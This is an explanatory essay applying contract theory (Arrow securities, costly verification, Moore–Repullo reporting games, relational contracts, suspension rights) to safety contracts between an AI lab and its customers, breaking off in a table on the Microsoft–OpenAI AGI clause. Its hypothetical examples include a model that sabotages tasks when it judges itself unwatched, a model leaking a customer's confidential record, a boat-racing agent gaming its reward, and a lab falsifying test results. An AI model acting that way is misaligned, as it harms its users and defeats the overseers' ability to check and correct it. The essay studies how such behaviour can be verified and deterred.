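# Contracts on AI safety outcomes that a court cannot verify

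## What a payment tied to an outcome needs in order to work

In a state-contingent contract, the amount one side pays depends on how things turn out. With fire insurance, for example, the insurer pays only if the house burns. Economists have studied such contracts since the early 1950s, at first as a way to move risk to people better able to bear it, and later also as a way to give people a reason to be careful.

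The company that develops an AI model, usually called a lab, knows far more than its customers about how it trained and tested the model. A customer who cannot judge the model in advance might prefer to pay more if it behaves safely and less if it does not. This works only if someone can find out how the model behaved and someone can make the losing side pay. Both are easy when software goes down for a day, but neither is easy when somebody has quietly altered a model's test results.

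The natural starting point is a paper in which these difficulties never come up.

### Arrow's securities

Kenneth Arrow's *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing*, presented in Paris in 1952 and published in English in 1964, is built on the idea of a state, which is one complete way things could turn out. A contract on AI safety needs at least two states, a good one and a bad one in which the model behaved unsafely by the contract's definition.

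Arrow imagines an economy with S possible states and C commodities, in which people may assign different probabilities to the states. The problem is to divide in advance what will be available in each state so that no other division would make everybody better off. One solution is a separate market for every commodity in every state, with one price today for wheat deliverable if the rains fail and another for wheat deliverable if they come. If people dislike risk, competitive trade in these claims can reach any such efficient division. But it requires S times C markets, so a hundred states and a thousand commodities would need 100,000 markets.

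His second solution needs far fewer markets. It has one security for each of the S states, which pays one unit of money if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. Arrow called these the elementary types; economists now call them Arrow securities. People trade the securities before they know the state. Once the state is known, holders of the security for that state collect their money, and everyone buys goods in C ordinary commodity markets. That makes S plus C markets, or 1,100 in the example.

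Nothing is lost if the prices match. Suppose a claim to one bushel of wheat in the drought state costs 30 cents today, the drought security costs 10 cents, and wheat will sell for $3 a bushel if the drought comes. Then three drought securities cost 30 cents and buy exactly one bushel in a drought. Arrow chooses prices so that this equality holds for every commodity in every state, which gives each person the same range of choices as before. Nobody will want to spend the money differently once the state arrives, because anyone who could afford a better basket then could have afforded it when planning, and would have chosen it. This requires people to foresee what each commodity will cost in each state, which is a demanding assumption. A set with one security of each type pays one unit of money whichever state arrives, so the S prices must add up to one.

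Any state-contingent payment is a bundle of these securities. A lab that promises $5m in the bad state has in effect issued five million bad-state securities. If the bad state has a 2% probability and the parties care only about the average payout, the promise is worth $100,000 on the day they sign.

Arrow assumes that payment is automatic. When a state occurs, "the money transfers determined by the securities take place", and nobody in the model checks which state occurred, disputes it or goes to court. This causes few problems for his own examples, company shares and bonds that may default, since a missed bond payment is hard to hide from the bondholder. He also takes the probabilities of the states as given, so nobody in his economy can make a bad outcome more likely by taking less care. An AI lab and its customer cannot rely on either assumption when they write a contract.

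### Who knows which state occurred

Actual contracts depend on far fewer contingencies than Arrow's theory would suggest. According to Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Arrow later attributed this to moral hazard and imperfect information. If a payment depends on an event, somebody must know whether the event happened, and often only one party does.

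Roy Radner had built this into Arrow's framework in 1968. Each trader in his economy sorts the states into groups and can tell the groups apart, but not the states within a group. As Townsend reports, Radner allowed two traders to contract only on events that both can distinguish. Suppose an AI service has three possible states: all is well, the lab has falsified a safety test, or the service is down. The lab can tell all three apart. The customer notices when the service is down but cannot tell a genuine test score from a false one. Under Radner's rule, the two may agree on a special payment for downtime but not for falsification, so the payment has to be the same whether the test was honest or not. With trades restricted like this, an equilibrium still exists, and it is efficient among the trades that people's information permits.

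The rule concerns what the two traders know and leaves out the person who would have to enforce their contract. That person matters in the theory that Oliver Hart developed with Sanford Grossman in 1986 and with John Moore in 1990. Hart illustrates the theory with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two firms could sign a contract fixing the quantity, quality and price of coal for years ahead, but any such contract will be incomplete, and what it leaves open affects whether the firms should merge or stay separate.

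The gaps arise partly because the parties fail to foresee some events, but the formal models require only that some facts are observable without being verifiable. A fact is observable if the parties to the contract can see it. It is verifiable if they can prove it, at acceptable cost, to a court or whoever else decides whether payment is due (the verifier). The plant's engineers and the mine's manager may both know that last month's coal was bad, but if the plant has burnt it and nobody kept a sample, a judge has only their conflicting accounts to go on.

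Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, appear to have been the first to connect this literature with AI. They treat the reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, as a contract between the designer and the machine, and argue that it will be incomplete for much the same reasons as a contract between people. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to spin in circles collecting them without finishing the race. The contract here is between the lab and its customer, but their account of what makes a fact "non-contractible" still applies. One reason is that the parties may be unable to describe the contingency in unambiguous terms. If they wrote down only the word "unsafe", a court could have every log of what a model did and still have no way to decide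 whether the conduct met that description.

Four situations are possible, depending on who knows the state and who can prove it. The examples are hypothetical.

A payment due today cannot depend on a state that nobody has observed, because nobody could say whether the payment is owed. Suppose a model has picked up a disposition to sabotage certain tasks when it judges that it is unwatched, but no occasion has yet arisen and the lab's tests have not found the disposition. If the model later acts on it, the sabotage itself may be visible. A contract could pay on that only if it has not yet expired, so the length of the contract matters a good deal.

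Suppose a contract requires a safety test, and only the lab sees the real result. If the model fails and someone at the lab secretly changes the result, the customer receives a pass, just as if the model had passed. Radner's rule excludes this case.

Both parties may know that an outcome occurred but be unable to prove it in court. Suppose a customer's confidential record turns up in a competitor's hands. The customer recognises a passage it had given only to the model, and the lab's engineers privately agree that the model must have leaked it. In court, the lab can point to the customer's own staff or to a break-in somewhere else, and the customer has no evidence to rule those out.

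A court can establish that a service went down for nine hours when the customer's monitoring, the lab's status page and complaints from a few thousand other users all show the same times.

What can be known or proved about an event can change. If the two sides agree beforehand to store tamper-proof logs with a third party, the leaked record may become provable. A whistleblower can reveal the falsified test. The contract depends on what can be known and proved when payment is due, and the parties can influence that before they sign.

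### A $10m order

Suppose a customer places a $10m order with a lab. The bad state would cost the customer $20m. The lab can cut the probability of the bad state from 10% to 2% by spending $0.6m on extra safety work.

The work is worth doing because it costs $0.6m and lowers the customer's expected loss by $1.6m, from $2m to $0.4m, for a net gain of $1m. But the lab pays for the work and the customer gets the saving. If the customer cannot see how much work the lab has done, the lab does better by skipping it. This is moral hazard, in which a party takes less care because others bear the loss and cannot see its effort.

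Now let the lab owe the customer a payment T in the bad state, and assume for the moment that a court can establish that state. The court does not need to know anything about the lab's effort. If the lab does the work, its expected cost is $0.6m plus 2% of T. If it does not, its expected cost is 10% of T. It will do the work only if

0.08 × T ≥ $0.6m, that is, T ≥ $7.5m.

| Payment T in the bad state | Lab's expected cost with the work | Lab's expected cost without it | Customer's uncovered loss in the bad state |
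| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $0.60m | $0 | $20m |
| $5m | $0.70m | $0.50m | $15m |
| $7.5m | $0.75m | $0.75m | $12.5m |
| $20m | $1.00m | $2.00m | $0 |

In the $5m row, the clause refunds half the order, but the lab still skips the work, and the customer only gets some money back more often. At $7.5m the lab is indifferent between doing the work and skipping it, and any larger refund makes doing the work the better choice for the lab.

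The lab will want a higher price in return. With T at $7.5m, it spends $0.6m on the work and expects to pay out another $0.15m, so it needs at least $10.75m to be as well off as under a $10m order with no clause. The customer, if it too cares only about averages, would pay up to $11.75m. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $1m difference is the net gain from the work.

The threshold depends on how much the work reduces the probability of the bad state, which is a problem for the outcomes that people in AI safety worry about most. If the bad state were a hundred times rarer, the same $0.6m would cut its probability from 0.1% to 0.02%, and T would have to be at least $750m. The work may still be well worth doing if the loss is large enough, but a lab that could not pay anything like $750m will not respond to the full threat, however good verification is.

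### Sharing risk and inducing care

The payment T serves two purposes, sharing risk and inducing care. The table's last column is about sharing risk, and the customer wants the uncovered loss there to be small. The two middle columns are about inducing care.

Arrow's paper and the textbook theory that grew out of it are about sharing risk. When only one party minds risk, the efficient arrangement puts all of it on the other, as HET Website's *Equilibrium with State-Contingent Markets* shows for two people and two states. A big lab with thousands of customers may be close to indifferent about a $20m swing on one order, while the same swing could ruin a small customer. That suggests setting T = $20m, which is also well above the $7.5m that care requires. A lab that bears the customer's whole loss also has a reason to do all the safety work that saves more than it costs, and no reason to do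 any other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the general form of this solution as selling the project to the agent: whoever makes the decisions pays a lump sum and then keeps all the returns. They say this requires an agent who does not mind risk and is not short of funds.

Without those conditions, sharing risk and encouraging care require different values of T. A young lab with one large customer, for example, may mind a $20m swing very much. Sharing risk then requires a small T, but encouraging care still requires $7.5m or more, so the parties have to accept a compromise that does neither perfectly.

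A payment can also insure the customer without encouraging the lab to take care, or the reverse. If the bad state has a probability of 10% whatever the lab does, T compensates the customer but changes nobody's behaviour. If the lab had to pay the $7.5m to a charity instead, its incentive would be just as strong, but the customer would still lose the full $20m. The trigger is the event or measurement that makes the payment fall due, and whether it is a good one depends on the payment's purpose. A trigger for insurance has to track the customer's loss, while one meant to encourage care only has to become noticeably less likely when the lab does its work.

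Insurance can leave the lab with too little incentive to do the safety work. Suppose an insurer covers 80% of whatever the lab has to pay and, because it cannot see whether the lab does the work, charges the same premium either way. The lab then bears only $1.5m of a $7.5m payment, and 8% of that is $0.12m, far less than the $0.6m needed. To restore the incentive, the payment T would have to rise to $37.5m, nearly twice the customer's loss. The contract can also create moral hazard for the customer. With T at $20m, the customer loses nothing in the bad state, so if some of the danger comes from how it deploys the model, it has little reason to reduce that danger.

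### When nobody can check

So far a court could establish the bad state. Remove the court's knowledge, and let the contract rely on what the parties report.

If the lab alone reports, it will name whichever state costs it less. Prescott and Townsend (1984), in *General Competitive Analysis in an Economy with Private Information*, express the requirement of honesty as a pair of inequalities. Call the two states 1 and 2. Let c(1) be what the reporter ends up with after reporting state 1, and c(2) what it ends up with after reporting state 2. U(c, s) is the value it puts on c when the true state is s. The reporter tells the truth in both states only if

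U(c(1), 1) ≥ U(c(2), 1) and U(c(2), 2) ≥ U(c(1), 2).

When c is a sum of money, and the reporter prefers more money to less in either state, the first inequality means that c(1) is at least as large as c(2), and the second means that c(2) is at least as large as c(1), so the two are equal and the payment cannot vary with the state. In Prescott and Townsend's economy, what people receive can vary with their private information because that information concerns their tastes, and people who want different things can each choose honestly from a menu. A lab choosing between paying $7.5m and paying nothing prefers to pay nothing in both states.

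Asking both sides does not rescue the clause. If the lab owes T only when both report the bad state, the lab will always report the good one. If it owes T when either reports the bad state, the customer will always report it. Let a coin decide whenever they disagree, and they will disagree every time, so that the lab pays half of T on average whatever happened. More elaborate rules fare no better, as long as the money only passes between the two and both care only about the average amount. Every dollar the lab saves is then a dollar the customer loses, and a game of that kind has a single value, the average payment that results when both play it well. The available reports and the payments attached to them are the same in both states, so the value is the same too. (Some games in which the parties report the state escape this argument by breaking one of its conditions.)

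This holds even if both parties know exactly what happened, as with the leaked record. The court can't act on what they both know when each can say whatever suits it. In the $10m order, the lab would then owe the same amount in both states. It could save $0.6m by skipping the work without owing any more, and the $1m net gain would be lost.

### What proof costs, and who has to supply it

Townsend analyses the case in which a party can prove the truth, but only by paying to do so. In his model a firm borrows from an outside investor, and only the firm knows its profits unless it pays to have them verified. He shows that the firm must pay a fixed sum whenever its profits are not verified, since it would otherwise always report whatever profits let it pay least. The firm will ask for verification only if the reduced payment plus the cost of verification is less than the fixed sum. Under the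 best contract this happens when profits are low, which makes the contract an ordinary loan with bankruptcy. The same mathematics also produces an insurance policy under which people do not claim for small losses.

Suppose that in the $10 million order only the lab knows the state, and proving it costs an amount m. The lab will never volunteer evidence that the state was bad, so the contract has to make the lab owe T unless it proves that the state was good. The incentive condition becomes T ≥ $7.5 million + m, which is bearable. But when the safety work is done, the state is good 98% of the time, so the parties pay for proof on almost every order. Once m exceeds about $1.02 million, this expense uses up the whole net gain.

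If the customer can also see the state, it can take on the burden of proof. It will pay for proof only in the bad state, which occurs 2% of the time, and it has no reason to bring a false claim, because the claim would fail and cost it m. If m is $1 million, the expected cost of proof is $20,000 per order, compared with $980,000 when only the lab can see the state. Observability is therefore valuable even though what the customer sees doesn't prove the state to a court, because it lets the parties pay for proof only when it is needed.

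Random checks can also reduce the cost of verification, and Townsend finds that they sometimes beat any fixed rule about when to verify. Suppose the lab reports the state and an auditor checks one in ten of its reports that all is well. The expected cost of proof falls from $980,000 to $98,000. But a lab in the bad state now has a 90% chance of getting away with a lie, so the penalty for being caught must be at least ten times the $7.5m it would owe by telling the truth, or $75m on a $10m order. This figure assumes, as Townsend does, that the auditor never mistakes the state.

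## Contracts that rely on the two parties alone

Proof costs money, and some outcomes cannot be proved at all. But when the lab and the customer both know what happened, they can in economic theory do without proof by writing into their contract the rules of a game in which each does best by being honest. A court then has to enforce only those rules, which depend on things it can easily establish, such as what each side reported and whether it paid a fine.

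A simple version would punish disagreement. The lab and the customer report the state at the same time, and if their reports differ, each pays $10m to a charity. Honesty is then stable, because a lab that expects the customer to tell the truth does best by telling the truth too. But it is just as stable for both to say "good" whatever happened, since neither gains by reporting something different from what it expects the other to say, and the lab then never pays. *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) removes the unwanted outcomes by making the parties move in turn.

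### A game for the lab and the customer

Here is a game of this kind for the $10m order, with a payment of $7.5m in the bad state. It uses a guarantee in which the lab promises to pay for any accident that a court can verify and that the model causes over the following year. Suppose this guarantee costs the lab $1m on average if the model has behaved safely so far and $5m if it has not.

1. The lab reports the state. If it reports the bad state, it pays the customer $7.5m and the game ends.
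2. If the lab reports the good state, the customer either accepts the report, in which case nobody pays anything, or challenges it.
3. After a challenge, the lab owes a $10m fine to a third party, who only holds the money and need not know anything about the model. The lab must also choose between giving the guarantee and paying $3m to avoid giving it. Either way, this money goes to the third party too. If the lab pays the $3m, the third party passes the $10m fine on to the customer. If the lab gives the guarantee, the customer owes the third party $10m as well.

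The table shows what each side gains or loses in the game, leaving aside the customer's $20m loss in the bad state.

| True state | What happens | Lab | Customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Lab reports good, customer accepts | $0 | $0 |
| Good | Lab reports good, customer challenges, lab gives the guarantee | −$11m | −$10m |
| Bad | Lab reports bad | −$7.5m | +$7.5m |
| Bad | Lab reports good, customer accepts | $0 | $0 |
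| Bad | Lab reports good, customer challenges, lab pays the $3m | −$13m | +$10m |

Solving such a game means starting with the last move. In the bad state, a challenged lab pays the $3m, because the guarantee would cost it $5m. The customer foresees this and will challenge a false report, because doing so earns it $10m. The lab foresees the challenge, so it would rather admit the bad state and pay $7.5m than lie and lose $13m. In the good state, a challenged lab gives the guarantee, which costs it only $1m. Challenging a true report would therefore cost the customer $10m, so it accepts the report. The lab ends up paying $7.5m in the bad state and nothing in the good one, the same amounts as if a court had seen the state, and neither party pays a fine.

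The order of moves matters because if the lab could commit in advance to giving the guarantee whenever the customer challenged, it could lie in the bad state and the customer would be afraid to object. But once the customer has challenged, carrying out that threat would cost the lab $2m more than backing down, so the customer has no reason to believe it. Economists call an outcome subgame perfect if it does not depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out when the time came. The game above has only one such outcome in each state, and the lab is honest in both.

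The earlier argument against reporting schemes does not apply to this game, because the fines go to neither party and the guarantee costs the lab more in the bad state than in the good one.

Moore and Repullo's method requires a pair of options that somebody would rank differently in the two states, and the guarantee can provide one only if its cost differs between them. A hidden flaw in a model may create that difference, because it makes future accidents more likely. If the model instead leaked a confidential record last March, through a fault the lab has since repaired, the leak may not affect the cost of any guarantee. The method may still work, because Moore and Repullo also treat the case of two partners whose wealth is all that differs between the states. If people are less willing to take a given gamble when they are poorer, a choice between gambles can reveal a loss. A customer that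 has just lost $20m might turn down a risk it would have taken the day before, so the customer would be the one to make the report and take the test.

Moore and Repullo's general theorem is that parties who know the state can use a game of at most three stages to bring about almost any rule for who gets what, provided there is something like money that everyone wants more of. Two parties also need an outcome that is bad for both, which large fines can provide. The games in the proof are much odder than the one above. Players raise flags and compete to name the highest number, and Moore and Repullo say they present these games "to demonstrate what is possible, not what is realistic".

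Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole applied this idea to contracts in 1999. According to *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014), they pointed out that when both parties observe something that affects their payoffs, a game of this kind can often make it effectively verifiable. If that is right, the gap between observable and verifiable facts should rarely matter, and much of the theory of incomplete contracts rests on a mistake. The argument is strong because it uses only the standard assumptions of the theory it challenges. But firms hardly ever sign contracts like this, and Maskin himself asked in 2002 why "the market for institutions has not stepped into the breach".

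### Renegotiation

One answer is that the parties would agree to cancel the fines before paying them, since the fines take money from both sides at once and both would be better off without them.

Suppose the lab and the customer can cancel the contract before any money has moved, and that they split the savings equally. In the bad state, the lab lies, the customer challenges, and the lab chooses the guarantee. Under the contract, the lab would then lose $15m and the customer $10m. Cancelling saves them $25m in total, or $12.5m each if the lab pays the customer $2.5m. Lying therefore costs the lab $2.5m, whereas honesty would have cost it $7.5m.

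The customer can use the same tactic in the good state. It challenges an honest report, the lab gives the guarantee, and the lab then faces a loss of $11m and the customer a loss of $10m. If they cancel and split the saving equally, the lab pays the customer $0.5m, compared with $2.5m in the bad state. Because the payment differs by only $2m between the states, the safety work from the earlier example would save the lab $0.16m on average, but it costs $0.6m.

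The third party might refuse to release the lab and the customer from what they owe. But with $25m at stake, they could afford to offer it a share, and it has no interest of its own in whether the lab tells the truth. Oliver Hart and John Moore, and separately Ilya Segal, developed the general argument in 1999 for settings in which many versions of a product are possible and nobody can tell in advance which one will be wanted. They showed that if the parties cannot bind themselves not to renegotiate, even the best possible contract may do little or no better than no contract. Defenders of Maskin and Tirole have to reply that parties can somehow bind themselves, but courts generally allow two firms to change their own contract whenever both agree.

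### A slight doubt about the state

The game also assumes that both sides know the state for certain, and that each knows the other knows. Philippe Aghion and four co-authors showed in 2012 that the two sides may not be honest when these assumptions are only nearly true.

Suppose the lab and the customer each judge the state correctly 99% of the time, their errors are independent, and everyone expects the lab to report its view honestly. The customer thinks the model behaved badly, but the lab reports the good state. One of them must be wrong, and since both are equally prone to error, their views cancel out. The customer therefore returns to its initial belief that the chance of the bad state is 2%. If it challenges, it will probably face an honest lab that gives the guarantee, and it will lose $10m, so it does not challenge.

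But the customer would also keep quiet if the lab were lying. A lab that sees the bad state can therefore report the good one and save $7.5m, so nobody can go on expecting it to be honest. This holds even if both parties are right 99.99% of the time. To have even odds of being right in such a disagreement, the customer would need to make mistakes about fifty times less often than the lab, but with AI models the lab normally has the better information.

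### Students playing the game

How much this matters in practice depends on how people behave, and two groups of economists have tested versions of the game on students. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), Aghion, Fehr and colleagues ran their main experiment with 348 undergraduates at the University of Melbourne, half as buyers and half as sellers. In each of twenty rounds, a pair traded a sealed container worth either 70 or 20 units to the buyer. The buyer announced a value and, if the seller did not object, paid half of it.

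If the seller challenged the buyer's announcement, the buyer paid a fine of 25. The buyer could then buy at 25 if it had announced 20, or at 75 if it had announced 70. If the buyer accepted, the seller received both the price and the fine. If the buyer refused, there was no trade and the seller also paid 25. A buyer who had lied about a container worth 70 ought to accept, because 25 is still a bargain, and an honest buyer ought to refuse.

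Each player learned about the container by seeing a ball drawn from it. In one version the ball's colour identified the container with certainty, and in others a few balls in each container were the wrong colour.

| Balls of the wrong colour | Buyers who announced 20 when their ball indicated 70 | Share of those lies that sellers challenged | Honest announcements of 20 that sellers challenged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
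| None | 30.8% | 93.4% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 45.9% | 85.2% | 20.7% |
| 10% | 52.2% | 88.6% | 18.8% |

The first row is surprising because nearly a third of buyers with a valuable container lied, even though sellers punished almost every lie and buyers who had lied nearly always took the offer. The rate was still around 24% in the last few rounds. When Aghion and colleagues ran a further test in which only 1% of the balls were misleading, people lied about as often as with 5%.

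Buyers seem to have lied because they feared that the seller would challenge an honest announcement. In a follow-up with 90 people, buyers put the chance that a seller would challenge an honest announcement of 70 at 30% on average, when the true figure was 9%. They put the chance of a challenge to a lie at 59%, when it was 85%. An honest buyer earns 35 units if the seller accepts and loses 25 if the seller challenges, while a liar earns 60 if the seller accepts and 20 if the seller challenges. Buyers' beliefs therefore implied an average payoff of about 17 units for honesty and 37 for lying, but sellers' actual behaviour made honesty worth about 30 and lying 26. Most of the buyers who told the truth also expected to earn less than they would by lying, so they were honest more out of conscience than because of the game's design. Buyers who lied in every round never found out that sellers rarely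 challenged honest announcements.

When Aghion and colleagues took away the seller's power to challenge an announcement of 70, lying fell sharply. In the second half of these sessions, the rate of lying was 7.1% when the balls were reliable and 27.0% when 10% were misleading. These sessions are the better guide to the game between the lab and the customer, where the customer cannot challenge a lab that admits the bad state. Maskin suggested to them another reason for optimism, that parties who design their own game would talk about how to play it. That might well reduce the fear, but it would not reduce real uncertainty about the state.

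### Revenge

The second experiment was more like the lab's problem, because the seller first had to decide how much effort to make. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines led people to retaliate against justified challenges.

According to the *Online Appendix* to Fehr and colleagues' article, high effort cost the seller 120 and made the good worth 260 to the buyer, while low effort cost 30 and made it worth 120. High effort was worth making because it raised the total gain from 90 to 140. The buyer announced a value, and the price rose by 15 for every 20 units added to the announcement. The fines were 250 on each side.

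Sellers made the high effort 57% of the time, and when they did, buyers slightly understated the value in 54% of cases. In theory, every seller should have made the high effort and every buyer should have told the truth. The smallest such lie was to announce 240 instead of 260, and sellers challenged it only 18% of the time. They were right to be cautious, because buyers turned down the offer that followed a challenge in about 80% of cases.

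A buyer whom the seller has caught in this smallest lie has already paid a fine of 250 and can now buy a good worth 260 for 245. Refusing costs the buyer 15. It costs the seller 745: the price of 245, the buyer's fine of 250, which the seller would have collected, and the seller's own fine of 250. The buyer loses only about two cents for each dollar the seller loses, so very little anger is enough to make refusing attractive.

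Adjusting the incentives helped only a little. When Fehr and colleagues made honesty more profitable for buyers, small lies fell to about one case in six, but buyers still refused most offers after a justified challenge. With smaller fines, only 34.5% of announcements were truthful. When players could choose whether to use the game, only 35% of pairs kept it in the version that favoured honesty and 36% in the version with smaller fines.

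They then redesigned the game to make use of anger. In the new version, the seller announces a value at the same moment as the buyer, and immediately pays a fine if the two announcements differ. The seller then has a grievance against a lying buyer, and has less to lose by challenging because the fine is already paid. According to the published article, this version produced high rates of truth-telling and efficiency, so such games can work between people. But the appendix shows that in some conditions both players may settle on the same false value, and a game that depends on how much the players resent each other is hard to design for strangers.

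In the game for the lab and the customer, a lab caught in a lie can give the guarantee out of spite. This costs the lab $2m more than backing down and leaves the customer $20m worse off, so each dollar of damage costs the lab ten cents. Student buyers would pay between 17 and 46 cents per dollar of damage after a justified challenge, according to estimates that Aghion and colleagues cite. Companies may be less vengeful than students, but a lab with thousands of customers may also have a commercial reason to retaliate, since it would deter the others from challenging.

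### When neither side knows

All these games can only bring into the open information that both parties already have. If neither the lab nor the customer has found a model's disposition to sabotage certain tasks, the lab sincerely reports the good state, and the customer has no grounds for a challenge. The lab then pays nothing whether or not it did its safety work, so the clause gives it no reason to do that work.

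It may even give both parties a reason to investigate less. The lab owes $7.5m if it investigates and the customer hears what it finds, but owes nothing if nobody investigates.

The game also fails when only the lab knows the state, as with a falsified test. A customer who challenged without knowing the state would lose $8m on average, because even if the lab has skipped the safety work, the bad state has a probability of only 10%, so the challenge would win $10m one time in ten and lose $10m the other nine. Moore and Repullo note that with more than two parties, it is enough for one person other than the reporter to know the truth. That person could in principle be an outside evaluator or an employee of the lab, but then the contract would no longer rely on the two parties alone.

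### Promises kept for the sake of future business

The parties can also do without a court. In a relational contract, nobody can force the lab to pay what it promised. It pays because it would otherwise lose the customer.

Suppose the relationship earns the lab g a year more than it could earn elsewhere. Let d, the discount factor, be what a dollar next year is worth to the lab today, allowing both for impatience and for the chance that the customer will leave for some other reason. A lab that refuses to pay T keeps T now and loses g in every later year. The future gains are worth

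g × (d + d² + d³ + …) = g × d/(1 − d)

today, so the lab pays voluntarily only if g × d/(1 − d) is at least T.

With g at $1.5m and T at $7.5m, a lab pays only if its d is above about 0.83. At d = 0.9 it has $13.5m of future business to protect, so it pays, but at d = 0.8 it has only $6m, so it doesn't. Suppose a lab discounts the future by 5% a year and thinks there is a 15% chance each year that the customer will switch to a rival's model anyway, which is not pessimistic in a market where the best model changes every few months. Its d is about 0.81, so it doesn't pay.

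The customer can give the lab a stronger reason to keep its promise by paying more, because the lab would then have more to lose by breaking it. At d = 0.8, the lab would keep its promise if it gained $1.875m a year, so raising the annual price by $375,000 would be enough.

The customer also needs a reason to be honest, since it could claim that the model misbehaved when it had not. If the lab knows the claim is false, it will refuse to pay, and the customer will lose the benefits of the relationship. Where the contract promises a bonus for safe behaviour, the customer may be tempted not to pay. Jonathan Levin showed in 2003 that such arrangements depend on the parties' joint gain from continuing the relationship. They can divide this gain however they like through the price, but the difference between the largest and smallest payments they promise cannot exceed its value.

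These contracts require less of the parties than the reporting games do, because there is no fine to cancel and no third party to bribe. But both parties still have to see what happened. Fehr and colleagues point out that models of this kind, including Levin's and a 2002 model by George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, assume that both parties can observe past behaviour but outsiders cannot.

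There is good evidence that people can sustain such arrangements. In an experiment published in 2004 by Martin Brown, Armin Falk and Ernst Fehr, students acting as firms hired others as workers over fifteen rounds. Firms paid a wage and asked for a level of effort, but in the main versions nobody enforced the effort. In one version participants kept their identification numbers throughout, so a firm could rehire a worker who had performed well. Long relationships formed, with generous wages and high effort, and firms dropped workers who shirked. In another version the numbers changed every round, and wages and effort were much lower.

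However, those firms saw exactly how much effort they had received in every round. A customer of an AI lab learns about a bad state only when one occurs and comes to light, which at a 2% chance per order happens once in fifty orders on average. Until then, the customer cannot tell a lab that would pay from one that would not.

Other customers may add to the pressure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a party who breaks an informal agreement can also lose business with outsiders, and may face criticism or feel shame. If ten customers worth $1.5m a year each would leave a lab that broke its word, the lab would stand to lose $60m even at d = 0.8. But those customers would have to hear about the dispute and decide whom to believe. If the dispute is over a leaked record and the lab blames the customer's own staff, they may reasonably believe neither side.

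### Losses too large for a promise

These contracts fall far short for the outcomes that people in AI safety worry about most. When the bad state was a hundred times rarer, the lab had to face a payment of $750m, which it would not make to keep future business worth $13.5m. Even at d = 0.9, the lab would need to gain $83m a year from a customer whose order is worth $10m.

The contract also needs a large g to make the lab pay after a disaster, but a disaster caused by the lab's model may reduce g to zero. Customers may leave and regulators may step in whether or not the lab compensates the victims, in which case the lab would have no future gains to protect by paying.

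Insolvency limits relational contracts just as it limits payments that a court enforces. It limits reporting games more, because a lab that lies must face a loss greater than the payment it is trying to avoid. Moore and Repullo assume that the parties can carry out every outcome of the game in every state, which rules out bankruptcy. A fine of $10m was enough for a payment of $7.5m. A payment of $750m would need a fine of similar size, and a lab that could not pay it would have no reason to fear a challenge.

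### Control in place of payment

In 1986, Grossman and Hart proposed instead that parties who cannot make payments depend on the state of the world can at least agree in advance who will make the decisions the contract leaves open. For a customer of an AI lab, the most useful of these decision rights is probably the right to suspend use of the model and stop paying, without giving a reason.

Suppose that $8m of the $10m order is still unpaid when the customer learns how the model has behaved. The rest of the service is worth $9m to the customer if the model is safe and nothing if it is not, so the customer will continue if the model is safe and stop if it is unsafe. If the lab saves nothing by ending the service, it loses $8m when the customer stops, which is more than the $7.5m needed to make the safety work worthwhile. A court only has to establish that the customer gave notice, not what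 the model did.

Such a contract also gives the parties little opportunity for revenge. Fehr and colleagues consider contracts under which neither party's report can affect how well the other does. When only the value to the buyer varies, these contracts set a fixed price and let the buyer take it or leave it. If the seller's costs vary too, the contract cannot include even that option, and it can no longer reward either party for care that benefits the other.

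The right to suspend has limits even in the simple case. It does not compensate the customer for any of the $20m it has lost. It is a weak incentive if the bad state is discovered when the customer has only one instalment left to pay. It also depends on the customer wanting to continue in the good state. If a rival offers the same service for $6m, the customer will leave in both states, and the lab loses $8m whether or not it was careful.

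But suspension can prevent harm, unlike a payment after the event. If the payment needed to induce care is more than a lab could afford, the power to switch the model off at the first warning may be worth far more than any promise of compensation, provided there is a warning and enough time to act on it.

It is harder to say who should hold such rights. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise the theory, control should go to the party whose decisions have the greater effect on joint profit, counting only decisions that the contract cannot specify. Taken literally, this often favours the lab, because its choices in training and testing matter more than anything the customer does. But this reasoning depends on the party with control also taking the resulting profits and losses, and a lab that keeps control of its model does not bear the customer's losses. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy emphasised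 that control also affects informal promises, because it determines what each side keeps after a quarrel. A customer that can use the model only through the lab's servers may hesitate to complain, since the lab can cut it off. If the customer runs its own copy, it can complain freely, but it also has less to lose from making a false claim.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe a 1997 model by Aghion and Tirole, which separates the right to decide from the ability to decide well. A customer that may suspend an AI model at any time, but learns about the AI's behaviour only from the lab, has the right to decide but not the ability to decide well. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent also puts less effort into gathering information when a well-informed principal is likely to overrule it. A lab that expects customers to suspend its AI model whenever the lab reports a problem may run fewer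 tests for problems.

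## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon's conditional investment

From 2019 to 2026, some of what Microsoft received for backing OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most of what people can do. AGI is a capability rather than a safety outcome, since reaching it doesn't determine whether a system behaves well or sabotages its users' work. The case is relevant here because billions of dollars depended on a condition that neither company could define precisely, even with excellent lawyers. They rewrote the terms several times before dropping the condition.

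In the $10m order, the relevant facts were hidden or hard to prove. Microsoft and OpenAI could both have had full access to a model and still disagreed about whether it was AGI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Suppose a model beats typical professionals at 60% of desk work, measured by wages, and desk work earns half of all wages. The model then outperforms people at 30% of paid work, which is well short of "most". If physical labour doesn't count, the figure is 60% and the model may qualify. The Charter doesn't specify whether physical labour counts, or whether "humans" means average workers or the best in each field. This is the kind of gap Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield meant by contingencies that nobody can describe unambiguously.

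### From a licence to a profit test

| Terms | Who decided | What depended on AGI | Who would gain from a false declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 licence | Not public | Microsoft's access to new technology | OpenAI |
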